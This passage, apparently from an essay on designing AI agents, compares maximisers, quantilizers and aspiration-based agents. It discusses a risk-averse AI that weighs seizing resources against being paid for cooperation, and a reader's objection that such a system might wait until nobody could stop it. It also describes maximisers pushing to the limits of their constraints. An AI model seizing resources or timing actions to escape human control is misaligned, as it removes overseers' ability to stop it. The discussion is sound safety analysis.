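
Most of the designs that add social behaviour still maximise something. Hughes and colleagues' agents maximise a reward that includes guilt or envy, Exanna agents maximise weighted payoffs, and SITAlign maximises helpfulness above a minimum of harmlessness. Only quantilizers and aspiration-based agents give up maximising the user's goal, and they are designed that way for safety, not to resemble people.

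Keeping the rational core has practical advantages. An agent with consistent preferences can't be exploited by a money pump. Its designers can examine its goal and constraints separately, and change a norm without rebuilding the rest. When it does something unexpected, they can look for the fault in its beliefs, goal or constraints. Finding the fault is much harder when behavior comes from a mix of identity, habit and emotion.

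An agent that maximises expected utility can also be cautious. Forethought's newsletter discusses AI systems that are cautious because they value each additional unit of resources less than the one before. If such a system's utility is the square root of its resources, a 10 percent chance of seizing 1,000,000 units has an expected utility of 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, the same as a guaranteed 10,000 units. A system that valued every unit equally would want a guaranteed 100,000. People could therefore secure the cautious system's cooperation by offering it far fewer resources. One reader objected that the system might wait until nobody could stop it, and risk aversion would offer no protection once success was certain.

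The weakness of this approach is that a maximiser will go as far as its constraints allow if doing so improves its objective. If the minimum score for harmlessness is −12 and a slightly more helpful answer scores −12, the agent has no reason to prefer a safer one. It will also cause harms that the designers failed to list if they help its objective, so a trading program could obey every rule of the exchange and still cause a crash. A quantilizer offers some protection against unlisted harms because it stays close to what people already do.

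The choice between these designs therefore depends on how completely people can state the goal and how much damage the agent could do. A truck agent that bids for deliveries has a clear cost to minimise and can do little except bid, so making it settle for a worse bid would waste fuel. An agent with access to a company's bank accounts and instructions to "increase profits" has a vague goal and many ways to cause harm. It would be sensible to limit how far that agent can depart from what a careful employee would do, even if that reduces profit.
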